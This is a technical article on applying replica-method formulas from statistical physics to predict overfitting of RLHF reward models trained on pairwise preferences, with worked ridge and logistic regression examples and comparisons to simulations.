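# Predicting how much a reward model overfits its preference data with the replica method

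## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences, and what it means to overfit them

A reward model scores a language model's possible responses to a prompt, giving higher numbers to better responses. Developers fit it to human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the judgements are noisy and limited in number, the reward model fits some of the noise as well as the preferences. The replica method, a calculation from statistical physics, gives exact formulas for how much noise certain regressions fit when they have many parameters. Whether those formulas can help a developer correct a reward model before using it to train a language model depends first on what kind of statistical object the reward model is, which in the simplest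 case is a fairly ordinary one.

### From comparisons to a logistic regression

The unit of data is a comparison: a prompt x, two responses A and B, and a label for which one an annotator preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To get from labels to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It sets the chance that the annotator prefers A to

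P(A over B) = s(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Here r is the gold reward, the true reward that generates the labels. If two responses have the same gold reward, each is preferred 50% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. The model cannot represent some preferences, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of rewards reproduces those choices.

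Training looks for a proxy reward r̂, the learned estimate of r, that makes the observed labels as likely as possible. That amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of the logistic loss

−log s(r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, rejected)).

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model that takes the prompt and the response as input, plus a small linear layer (the "head") that turns the model's final hidden state into a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this architecture in detail and notes that developers most commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

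We write φ(x, A) for that hidden state, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and β̂ for the weights of the head. The proxy reward of A is β̂·φ(x, A), and the proxy reward difference is β̂·z, where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the feature difference. Substituting this into the loss gives logistic regression with z as the input and the label as the outcome. The regression has no intercept, because swapping A and B has to turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. This approach long predates language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall (1973) with making ability a linear combination of features, and Bockenholt (1988) with casting Bradley-Terry as a special logistic regression.

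The equivalence is exact only while φ stays fixed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a practice of training only the new last layer, which keeps φ fixed. But according to Liu and colleagues, modern reward models are often trained end to end, which changes φ as well. Using the frozen-feature case to approximate end-to-end training is one of the weaker points of the approach.

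The loss depends only on reward differences, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant c(x) added to the reward of every response to prompt x, because it cancels from r(x, A) − r(x, B). This does little harm. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such a term changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the best policy under the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. However, proxy rewards for different prompts are not directly comparable. Similarly, a feature that depends only on the prompt takes the same value for A and B, so its difference is always zero and its weight is arbitrary. The relevant parameter count is therefore the number of directions in which feature differences vary, which can be smaller than the length of φ.

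### Four errors that share a name

Let β be the gold coefficients, so that the gold reward difference is β·z. The fitted β̂ has a lower average loss than β on the training comparisons, because the fit minimises that loss. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, β̂ has a higher expected loss than β on new comparisons from the same source, because β has the lowest possible expected loss there. Overfitting is the expected sum of these two differences in loss, which equals the generalisation error (the expected loss on new comparisons) minus the training loss. In classical theory, each difference is about p/(2n) on average for p fitted parameters and n comparisons, when n is far larger than p.

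Developers more often look at a related quantity, the **gap between training and test accuracy**. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the proxy scores the preferred response higher. It is easy to measure but coarse, because it depends only on the sign of β̂·z. Even the gold reward's accuracy is below 100%, since annotators sometimes pick the response with the lower gold reward.

A **reward scale that is too large** does not change accuracy. If fitting multiplies every coefficient by 1.5, every ranking stays the same. But where the gold difference is 2 and 88% of annotators would prefer A, the proxy difference is 3 and the model predicts 95%. The inflation factor α⋆ is the average factor by which fitting multiplies the true coefficients.

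Each fitted coefficient equals the gold coefficient stretched by a factor α⋆, plus a random error with standard deviation σ⋆. These random errors turn the fitted vector away from the gold one. Unlike stretching, this **error in direction** changes rankings, and rescaling cannot correct it. It also lowers the reward correlation ρ, which is the correlation between gold and proxy reward differences on new comparisons.

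*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "generalization gap" for a different quantity, **error on unfamiliar responses**, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses. If the policy writes at lengths or in formats that were rare in the data, the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that has learned length as a stand-in for quality could do well on held-out comparisons and badly on these responses. The formulas for α⋆ and σ⋆ apply to new data from the training distribution, so they don't predict this error.

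### Parameters per comparison

Textbooks teach that maximum likelihood, the fitting method above, is approximately unbiased in large samples, and a common rule of thumb counts five or ten observations per parameter as large. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested this with n = 4000 simulated observations and p = 800 coefficients, or five observations per coefficient. They set the signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true log-odds, to √5 ≈ 2.24, so about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. In a reward model, these log-odds are the gold reward differences.

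The fitted coefficients scattered around 1.499 times their true values. Coefficients whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. With ten observations per parameter, the coefficients were still inflated by a factor of 1.168. Both sample sizes are large enough by the rule of thumb.

For a given γ, the size of these errors depends on the dimension ratio κ = p/n, here 0.2 and 0.1. The theory describes the proportional limit, in which p and n both grow without bound while κ stays fixed. The textbook result instead keeps p fixed as n grows, so κ goes to zero. If the features have unit variance, each coefficient has a random error of order 1/√n. A predicted reward difference adds up p such errors, so its error variance is of order p/n, which is κ. This variance vanishes in the textbook limit, where the fit converges to the truth, but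 it remains if p grows in proportion to n and κ stays at 0.2.

That explains the random scatter. The scale is biased upward because a model with many free coefficients can fit noise in the labels. This makes the training comparisons look more decisive than they are, so the likelihood peaks at too large a scale. In the extreme, some choice of coefficients ranks every training comparison correctly, and the likelihood keeps rising as the scale goes to infinity, so there is no finite estimate. If the labels are pure coin flips, this happens once κ passes 1/2. Sur and Candès find that α⋆ tends to 1 as κ tends to 0, which matches the textbook result.

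Liu and colleagues list a feature dimension of 4096 for LLaMA 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. A linear reward head on those features, fitted to 20,480 comparisons, would have κ = 0.2, the same as the simulation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) collected up to 300,000 comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and the same head fitted to that many would have κ of about 0.014. Counting all seven billion weights as parameters would raise that to more than 20,000. κ therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a parameter. These ratios are simple divisions, not published estimates.

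### Why selection changes what matters

Developers use reward models to pick outputs in two standard ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other method trains the language model to raise its expected proxy reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance as the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log-ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. The KL budget K is the largest divergence allowed. Instead of fixing K, developers often subtract τ times the divergence from the reward. N and K each measure optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure selects for high proxy reward.

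With the penalty version, the best policy gives each response its old probability times exp(r̂/τ), up to normalisation. A reward 1.5 times too large under penalty τ therefore gives the same policy as the correct reward under a penalty of τ/1.5, so the developer optimises harder than intended. Scale does not affect best-of-N, because multiplying all scores by 1.5 does not change which response scores highest.

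Reward errors that have little effect on average can dominate once outputs are selected for high reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two occur 49% of the time each and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6, while the third occurs 2% of the time and has quality 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious score on which the rare output does very well. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward. The proxy still does well by the usual measures. Its correlation with quality under the original distribution is 0.88, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs correctly.

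The paper stops there, but the effect of best-of-N is easy to calculate from the same numbers. Average quality is 0.74 with no selection, rises to 0.84 at N = 4, and falls to 0.54 at N = 64, when most batches contain the bad output and it is selected every time it appears. More comparisons would not fix this proxy, because its error is systematic and not a result of limited data. For other kinds of error too, the relevant figure is the error at the selected output. Liu and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) locates the danger in the high-reward region. A proxy that is inaccurate there can look acceptable at small KL, but its win rate then collapses as KL grows.

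A good score under the proxy isn't reassuring either, because the proxy ranks the winner of best-of-N above a fresh sample with probability N/(N + 1), whatever the proxy's quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives both this result and a lower bound on regret (the shortfall in gold reward) that grows like the reward model's error times √N.

### The argument

The case for using replica formulas on reward models has four premises.

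1. The theory gives the error of a fitted linear reward model exactly, in the proportional limit, from a few quantities such as κ and γ.
2. Real reward models satisfy the theory's assumptions well enough. The main ones are fixed features, well-behaved feature differences, Bradley-Terry labels, and comparisons that are independent of one another.
3. A developer can estimate the theory's inputs from the preference data, without access to the gold reward.
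4. The resulting correction improves what optimisation produces.

The first premise has the strongest initial support. Sur and Candès assumed independent features, and hidden states are not independent, but *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends their theory to features with arbitrary covariance. The fourth premise is less secure than it may look. If the correction only shrinks all rewards by a common factor, best-of-N picks the same responses as before, so any benefit has to come from choosing a different N or penalty, or from a correction that changes rankings.

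As of early December 2026, literature searches found no published replica calculation for a reward model trained on preferences. Existing theory for this setting mostly provides bounds. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the estimation error of maximum likelihood, and *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticizes many such bounds for depending on quantities nobody can compute. The work with the most similar method is probably *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyses regression at a fixed ratio of dimensions to data and then selects among samples with an imperfect reward. However, that reward is a given vector at some distance from the truth, rather than one fitted to comparisons.

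The work closest to this subject is by Aouad and colleagues, who use information theory to show that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their upper limit on this gain holds for any way of using the comparisons, so a developer cannot use it to determine how far off one particular fitted reward model is.

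## How the replica method predicts generalisation error

The replica method calculates the error of a fitting procedure, averaged over the training sets it might have received. Physicists developed it for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with impurities at random positions. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* credits the basic trick to Kac in the 1960s, and Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, date the first spin glass models to the 1970s. Physicists wanted the properties of a typical sample without knowing where each impurity sat, much as someone studying overfitting wants the error from a typical training set without knowing each data point.

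The easiest case to follow is ridge regression, which uses squared error in place of the logistic loss. Suppose that for each comparison i the annotator, instead of picking a winner, reports a noisy number for how much better A is than B:

yᵢ = β·zᵢ + εᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the feature difference, β holds the gold coefficients, and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance v. The feature differences are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix C. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, call this kind of set-up the teacher-student scenario: a teacher generates data from a known rule, and a student who sees only the data tries to recover the rule. The student picks the coefficients w that minimise

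E(w) = ½ ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + ½ nλ|w|²,

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The minimiser is the fitted vector β̂. The goal is to find the excess error, meaning the average of (β̂·z − β·z)² over new comparisons. The test error is the excess error plus v, because a new outcome carries its own noise.

### The training loss as an energy

Physicists treat E(w) as the energy of a system whose state is w. At temperature T, the system is in state w with probability proportional to exp(−E(w)/T). As T falls towards zero, this distribution concentrates on the state with the lowest energy, which is β̂. The normalising constant of the distribution is the partition function,

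Z = ∫ exp(−E(w)/T) dw,

and −T log Z tends to the minimum training loss as T goes to zero. Log Z also gives access to other quantities. If one adds a small multiple of some quantity to the energy and differentiates log Z with respect to that multiple, the result is the quantity's average, up to a known factor.

The training data are random, but they stay fixed in E(w) while w varies, just as the impurities in a magnet stay in place while its atoms' magnetic moments flip. So we compute log Z for fixed data and then average it over data sets.

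The logarithm of Z has to be taken before averaging. Averaging Z first would be much easier but gives the wrong answer, as *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues) illustrates with coin flips. If a fair coin is flipped N times and Z is 2 raised to the number of heads, a typical value of Z is about 2^(N/2), but the average is (3/2)^N. With 100 flips, the average is about 360 times the typical value, because a few runs with unusually many heads contribute most of it. Log Z is the number of heads times log 2, so its average describes a typical run well.

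The partition function of a regression behaves the same way because it also involves a product of many random factors. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its value on one large random sample is close to its average over samples. Montanari and Sen prove that log Z is self-averaging in the model they study. A developer has only one preference data set, so an average over hypothetical data sets is informative about it only if the quantity hardly varies between them.

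### Copying the regression m times

Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, while averages of powers are often manageable. The replica identity connects the two:

average of log Z = limit, as m → 0, of (1/m) log(average of Z^m).

The identity holds because Z^m = 1 + m log Z + terms of order m². The average of Z^m is therefore approximately 1 + m × (average of log Z) when m is small, and its logarithm is approximately m × (average of log Z). In the coin example, the right-hand side per flip is 0.405 at m = 1, 0.353 at m = 0.1 and 0.347 at m = 0.01. The correct value is ½ log 2, or 0.347.

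When m is a whole number, Z^m is a product of m identical integrals, so we can read it as the partition function of m copies, or replicas, of the regression. Each copy a has its own coefficients wₐ, but all share training data. The copies are independent when the data is fixed, but averaging over the data couples them.

The unpenalised case is short enough to work through by hand. Take λ = 0, let C be the identity matrix, and let there be more comparisons than parameters. On a single comparison, copy a has the residual

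rₐ = ε − (wₐ − β)·z.

Over random draws of z and ε, the m residuals are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance of rₐ and r_b is Q_ab + v, where

Q_ab = (wₐ − β)·(w_b − β).

The problem becomes tractable because the data average depends on the m vectors of p coefficients only through the small m × m table Q. The entries of Q are the order parameters, and the diagonal entry Qₐₐ equals the excess error of copy a.

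Two factors now determine the average of Z^m. A standard Gaussian integral gives det(I + (Q + v)/T)^(−1/2) for each comparison, with v added to every entry of Q, and n independent comparisons raise this to the nth power. The other factor counts how many sets of coefficient vectors share the same Q. To leading order, this volume grows like det(Q)^(p/2). Together,

average of Z^m ≈ ∫ exp{ (p/2) log det Q − (n/2) log det(I + (Q + v)/T) } dQ.

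Both terms in the exponent grow in proportion to n, so for large n a single value of Q, found in the saddle-point step, contributes nearly all of the integral.

Searching over all tables Q would be awkward, especially since m will eventually go to zero. The numbering of the copies is arbitrary, though, so a natural guess is that they are interchangeable. Every diagonal entry then equals q + δ and every off-diagonal entry equals q. This assumption is replica symmetry. It leaves two unknowns, and m becomes an ordinary number in the formula. Keeping only terms proportional to m gives

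(1/m) log(average of Z^m) → (p/2)[log δ + q/δ] − (n/2)[log(1 + δ/T) + (q + v)/(T + δ)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/δ = n/(T + δ), so δ = κT/(1 − κ), where κ = p/n. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero, and using the first equation, gives

q = κ(q + v), and therefore q = κv/(1 − κ).

(One looks for a stationary point here and not a maximum. With m between 0 and 1, the number of pairs of copies, m(m − 1)/2, is negative, which can turn maxima into minima.)

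As T goes to zero, δ vanishes. All the copies then sit at the same point, β̂, and the excess error is κv/(1 − κ).

The equation q = κ(q + v) means that the excess error q is κ times the total test error q + v. Solving for q and expanding in powers of κ gives q = v(κ + κ² + κ³ + …). The first term, pv/n, is the classical answer for a fixed number of parameters, and the classical theory leaves out the later terms. The table compares them. Its last column gives the reward correlation ρ, assuming that the gold reward differences have the same variance as the noise (γ² = v).

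| κ | Classical excess error | Excess error κv/(1 − κ) | Training error | Reward correlation ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10v | 0.11v | 0.9v | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.20v | 0.25v | 0.8v | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50v | 1.00v | 0.5v | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.90v | 9.00v | 0.1v | 0.32 |

The excess error equals the noise variance at κ = 0.5 and is nine times that at κ = 0.9. The training error falls as κ rises, so the fits with the lowest training error generalise worst.

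We can check this case without replicas. For Gaussian features, a standard result about inverse covariance matrices gives the exact average excess error at finite size as pv/(n − p − 1). With 1,000 comparisons and 500 parameters, this is 1.002v, while the replica method gives v. With 900 parameters, it is 9.09v, while the replica method gives 9v. The limiting formula is therefore accurate at ordinary sizes, though less so near κ = 1.

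### The effective ridge

With a penalty and a general covariance matrix the steps are the same, except that the overlap between w and β becomes an additional order parameter. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, state the result for independent data, which they describe as well known. Let s₁, …, s_p be the eigenvalues of C, which are the variances of the feature differences along its principal directions, and let βⱼ be the gold coefficient along direction j. The effective ridge λₑ is the solution of

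λₑ = λ/(1 − κd₁), where d₁ = (1/p) ∑ⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λₑ).

Since λₑ appears on both sides, one usually solves this numerically. The excess error is then a bias term plus a noise term:

excess error = B/(1 − κd₂) + v·κd₂/(1 − κd₂),

where B = ∑ⱼ βⱼ² sⱼ λₑ²/(sⱼ + λₑ)² and d₂ = (1/p) ∑ⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + λₑ)².

With unlimited data, ridge regression would keep a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) of the gold coefficient in direction j. With limited data, the effective ridge λₑ replaces λ, so the fraction kept is sⱼ/(sⱼ + λₑ) on average. Because λₑ is larger than λ, a finite sample shrinks the coefficients as if the developer had chosen a stronger penalty, and it shrinks those in low-variance directions most. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives the same formulas from random matrix theory, and recovers the earlier replica results in a few lines of algebra.

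d₁ is the average fraction kept, so pd₁ is an effective number of parameters. Statisticians call this number the fitted degrees of freedom, and κd₁ is its value per comparison. The bias term B measures the signal lost to shrinkage. Both terms contain the factor 1/(1 − κd₂), which plays the same role as 1/(1 − κ) in the unpenalised case. If λ goes to zero while κ is below 1, then λₑ also goes to zero, d₁ and d₂ both become 1, and the excess error returns to κv/(1 − κ). This holds for any invertible C, so without a penalty the excess error doesn't depend on whether the features have equal variances.

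A penalty can greatly reduce the excess error. With κ = 0.9, features of unit variance, and v = |β|² = 1, the excess error is 9 without a penalty. Setting λ = 0.1 gives λₑ = 0.316, a bias term of 0.12 and a noise term of 1.08, for a total of 1.20. The best choice is λ = 0.9, which gives 0.41 + 0.18 = 0.59. The formula for this optimum is λ = κv/|β|², so using it requires knowing the signal and noise in advance. Bordelon and colleagues derive an equivalent closed form for features of equal variance and plot it against simulated regressions in 800 dimensions.

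Squared error gives unbiased coefficients when λ = 0 and κ is below 1, and otherwise shrinks them on average. The inflation by a factor of 1.5 in Sur and Candès's simulation comes from the logistic loss, which needs a separate calculation.

### Why the error peaks when parameters equal comparisons

As κ approaches 1 from below, κv/(1 − κ) goes to infinity because a finite training set samples some directions poorly, even if the features have unit variance in every direction. By random matrix theory, the smallest sample variance is about (1 − √κ)², which is 0.086 at κ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at κ = 0.9. The fit estimates the coefficient in each direction by dividing by the sample variance there, so any noise along a poorly sampled direction becomes a very large coefficient error. New comparisons have unit variance in that direction, so the coefficient error causes large prediction errors.

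At κ = 1 the fit has just enough freedom to match every training outcome exactly, noise included, and usually only one set of coefficients does so. Above κ = 1 many sets do. Letting λ shrink to zero selects the smallest of them, and for features of unit variance the formula becomes

excess error = |β|²(1 − 1/κ) + v/(κ − 1).

The noise term now falls as parameters are added, a pattern that machine learning researchers call double descent. If v = |β|² = 1, the excess error falls from about 10.1 at κ = 1.1 to 1.5 at κ = 2, but it stays above 1 however large κ becomes. Ignoring the data and always predicting zero would do better, with an excess error of exactly 1. Overparameterised models do better when the signal lies mainly in a few high-variance directions, which this example rules out by assumption.

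A positive penalty keeps λₑ above zero and κd₂ below 1, which removes the infinity. In simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, a moderate penalty prevents the peak altogether. If the penalty is too weak, adding data can make the fit worse over some range of sample sizes.

### Estimating test error from training error

So far the formulas require β, v and C, and a developer knows none of them. The developer does know the training error, though, and it has a matching formula. Atanasov and colleagues give the average squared training residual as (λ/λₑ)² times the test error. Since λ/λₑ = 1 − κd₁, one can rearrange this to get

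test error ≈ training error/(1 − κd₁)².

This is generalised cross-validation (GCV), which statisticians have used since at least the 1970s. More recent work has shown that it becomes exact in the proportional limit. GCV is useful because κd₁ is also observable, and computing it doesn't require the gold coefficients or the noise variance. It equals (1/n) ∑ⱼ ŝⱼ/(ŝⱼ + λ), where the ŝⱼ are the eigenvalues of the training features' sample covariance matrix and λ is the penalty the developer actually used.

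The earlier examples show the size of the correction. At κ = 0.9 with no penalty, the training error is 0.1v. Dividing it by (1 − 0.9)² gives 10v, which is the excess error of 9v plus the noise variance v. With λ = 0.1 and v = |β|² = 1, the training error is 0.22 and κd₁ is 0.684. Dividing 0.22 by (1 − 0.684)² gives an estimate of 2.20, which matches the excess error of 1.20 plus the noise variance of 1.

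The square in the denominator comes from leaving out one comparison at a time. If one refits the regression without comparison i, the error in predicting yᵢ is the original residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value. The average leverage is exactly κd₁. With many independent Gaussian features, every leverage is close to this average, so each residual grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − κd₁) and its square by about 1/(1 − κd₁)².

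For ridge regression, GCV estimates the total test error without access to the gold reward. This is most of what a correction needs, but the developer must still separate the excess error from v. Without a penalty and below κ = 1, this is easy because the training error divided by 1 − κ estimates v. An unpenalised fit above κ = 1 has zero training error and one degree of freedom per comparison, so GCV gives 0/0 and the developer has to use a small positive λ. GCV also assumes independent data, and Atanasov and colleagues show that it fails when samples are correlated, as comparisons that share a prompt or an annotator may be.

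### How much of this has a proof

The derivation above is not mathematically rigorous in two places. First, the replica identity takes m to zero at a fixed sample size, but the saddle-point step has already sent the sample size to infinity. Second, the expression for the average of Z^m comes from counting copies, so it makes sense only for positive whole numbers m, yet the calculation applies it near m = 0. In *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, Montanari and Zhou (2026) consider the swapped limits the lesser problem and the extrapolation from whole numbers the critical step.

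Montanari and Sen point out that the replica identity is correct, but that the growth rates of the average of Z^m at whole-number m do not determine the average of log Z. For example, let Z equal e^(2N) with probability e^(−N/2) and e^(xN) otherwise, where x is 0 or 1. The rare event dominates the average of Z^m, which grows like e^((2m − ½)N) at every positive whole number m for either value of x. The average of log Z, however, is close to xN. A successful replica calculation therefore depends on choosing the right formula to extrapolate, and assuming replica symmetry is one way to choose it.

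For ridge regression the choice is right, since the same answer can be proved with random matrix theory. For other convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima, mathematicians have found several alternatives to the replica argument. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) review the main ones in *High-Dimensional Statistics* and call the replica method "powerful, though non-rigorous".

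**Approximate message passing** is an algorithm like gradient descent, but with a correction term that makes each iterate look like a multiple of the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise of a known size. If the algorithm converges to the minimiser of the loss, the final noise level gives the error of the fit. Proving convergence often requires some form of strong convexity.

**Gaussian comparison** replaces the n × p matrix of random features with two random vectors. Gordon's inequality relates the original minimisation problem to this simpler one, and for convex problems the two have the same limiting error. The simpler problem reduces to a few scalar unknowns, which correspond to the order parameters.

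Other proofs leave out one feature or one observation and track how little the fit changes. These proofs also rely on convexity, which keeps the fit stable. The proofs mostly assume Gaussian features. This assumption is fairly harmless for ridge regression because, as Atanasov and colleagues note, other data with the same means and covariances give the same limiting error under general conditions.

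### When copies stop being interchangeable

If the loss has a single minimum, all the copies settle there as the temperature falls, and there is little reason to doubt replica symmetry. If it has many well-separated minima of nearly equal depth, two copies may settle in the same minimum or in different ones. Their overlaps then take several values, which a single number q cannot describe. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking, and Parisi's extension of the method handles it by replacing q with a function.

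Replica symmetry can hold even when the loss is non-convex. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) proves the replica-symmetric formulas for a class of non-convex regressions on Gaussian data, provided that an inequality called the replicon condition holds. The condition can be checked from the solved order parameters alone. For ridge regression, the condition is κd₂ < 1, where κd₂ also appears in the denominator of the error formula, and it holds for every positive λ. When the condition fails, the replica-symmetric formulas are wrong.

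In that regime it is also less clear which error to predict. Montanari and Zhou study models whose best possible fit may be one that no efficient algorithm can find. They therefore calculate the training and test error of a particular message-passing algorithm, which they expect to be the best among efficient methods. In a simulation where the fitted function differed in form from the one that generated the data, the errors of ordinary gradient descent closely matched those predictions. A theory of non-convex fitting can therefore still be accurate, but it has to describe the algorithm as well as the loss.

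Another potential problem is a mismatch between the assumed model and the real source of the data. In *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear regression models*, Coolen, Sheikh and colleagues (2020) warn that this mismatch can break replica symmetry, and suggest that it is the most likely cause when replica predictions fail in practice. Montanari and Sen note that the replica-symmetric solution is correct for Bayesian estimation in their model when the assumed signal and noise match the true ones.

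For reward models, the warning seems to apply mainly to end-to-end training. With a linear head on frozen features, the logistic loss is convex however the labels were produced, so it cannot have separated minima. Labels that violate the Bradley-Terry model would still make the predictions wrong, but because the calculation's inputs would be incorrect. When training also changes the features, the loss is no longer convex, and neither the proofs nor the symmetry argument applies.

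### Exact values compared with bounds

Coolen and colleagues describe the physicists' approach as typical-case analysis, in contrast to the worst-case analysis more common in statistics and computer science. A worst-case bound holds for every data distribution in some class, whereas the replica formulas give the value that almost every large data set from one specified distribution will produce.

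A bound can be true and still be too loose for correcting an estimate. For example, the excess error of unpenalised regression is at most 10κv for every κ up to 0.9. This bound is 5v at κ = 0.5 and v at κ = 0.1, while the actual excess errors are v and 0.11v. A developer who adjusted rewards by the bound would overcorrect by a factor of five in the first case and nine in the second. Many theoretical results are looser still, because they give only the rate at which error falls with n and leave the constant unspecified. Maleki and colleagues count excellent agreement with practical data among the main advantages of the proportional limit, along with precise constants, which allow direct comparisons between methods that share the same rate.

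The replica formula is more precise than a bound, but its prediction can be too high or too low if the real feature differences are unlike the assumed ones. A bound remains valid even for the least favourable distribution in its class. The replica method also requires a separate calculation for each loss. Bordelon and colleagues regard cross-entropy, the family that includes the logistic loss, as generally unsuited to the method. Coolen and colleagues nevertheless complete the calculation for generalised linear models of any kind, including logistic regression, and obtain order-parameter equations for each.

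## Inflated and noisy rewards: predictions for the logistic preference loss

The replica calculation for logistic regression follows the same steps as for ridge regression until the average over a single comparison. For squared error, that average is a Gaussian integral with a closed form. The logistic loss has no closed form, but as the temperature falls to zero the peak of the integrand dominates, leaving a one-variable minimisation for each comparison. Coolen and colleagues do this calculation assuming replica symmetry. Without a penalty, they get equations for three unknowns: the length of the fitted vector along the gold coefficients, its length at right angles to them, and the sensitivity of a prediction to its own label. Sur and Candès had already found equations for the same unknowns in 2018, using approximate message passing and leave-one-out arguments. The two systems agree after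 a change of units, which is needed because Coolen and colleagues write the log-odds as twice the linear predictor.

### The three equations

Sur and Candès give every feature difference a variance of 1/n, which only changes the units of the coefficients. Take one comparison and measure all differences as preferred response minus rejected response. Let G be the gold reward difference, and let P be the proxy difference predicted by a fit to all the other comparisons. Then

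P = αG + √κ σZ,

where α is the inflation factor, σ is the residual noise and Z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of G. If one ignored the label, G would be Gaussian with mean zero and variance γ². The preferred response usually has the higher gold reward, however, so averages have to give each value of G an extra weight of 2s(G). Angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote this weighted average.

Now add the comparison to the training data. Its prediction moves from P to the value t that minimises

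χ log(1 + exp(−t)) + ½(t − P)².

The map from P to t is the proximal operator of the logistic loss. It balances agreement with the new label, which favours a large t, against staying close to P, the value implied by the rest of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = P + χs(−t), where χ sets how easily the prediction moves. The prediction therefore moves by χ times s(−t), the probability that the updated model still gives to the wrong answer.

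For example, Sur and Candès's solution for κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5 has χ = 0.96. A held-out prediction of 2, which agrees with the label, moves only to 2.10. A held-out prediction of −1, which disagrees with the label, moves to −0.42, and the model's probability for the observed label rises from 27% to 40%. The fit therefore adjusts most to labels that disagree with its held-out predictions, including labels that are noise.

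Three conditions determine α, σ and χ. The noise satisfies

κ²σ² = ⟨(t − P)²⟩.

Each label moves the coefficients a little, and the random parts of these movements add up to σ. With squared error, t − P is κ times the held-out residual and the excess error is κσ², so this condition reduces to the earlier result q = κ(q + v).

The inflation factor comes from

0 = ⟨G(t − P)⟩.

At the minimum of the training loss, the labels' pulls on the coefficients cancel in every direction, including the gold one. In the classical limit, t = P = αG, and the pulls cancel at α = 1. With many parameters, P contains noise and t has moved towards the label. Both effects weaken the link between the gold difference and the remaining error s(−t), so the pulls cancel only at a larger α.

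The sensitivity χ comes from

1 − κ = ⟨1/(1 + χs(t)s(−t))⟩.

When P changes by a small amount, t changes by the fraction of that amount given in brackets. One minus this fraction is the comparison's leverage, so the condition sets the average leverage to κ, as in unpenalised ridge regression.

One solves the three equations numerically. Their only inputs are κ and γ, so the predictions depend on the gold coefficients only through the single number γ. A developer knows neither the coefficients nor γ, but can estimate γ from the data.

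### How accurate the predictions are

At γ² = 5, the equations reproduce the inflation factors from Sur and Candès's simulations (1.168 at κ = 0.1 and 1.499 at κ = 0.2) and give σ⋆ = 3.347 and 4.744. In the same units, the gold coefficients have a root-mean-square size of √(γ²/κ), or 7.1 and 5.0. At five comparisons per parameter (κ = 0.2), the noise in an estimated coefficient is almost as large as a typical gold coefficient.

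These are limits for infinite n and p, so Sur and Candès checked how quickly finite samples approach them. They kept κ at 0.1, set half the true coefficients to 10 and the rest to zero, and fitted 68,000 simulated data sets at each sample size.

| | n = 2,000 | n = 4,000 | n = 8,000 | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation factor | 1.1703 | 1.1687 | 1.1681 | 1.1678 |
| Residual noise | 3.3567 | 3.3519 | 3.3489 | 3.3466 |

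The theory is within 0.3% even with 200 parameters and 2,000 observations, so finite-size error is a minor concern for reward models, which usually have more data.

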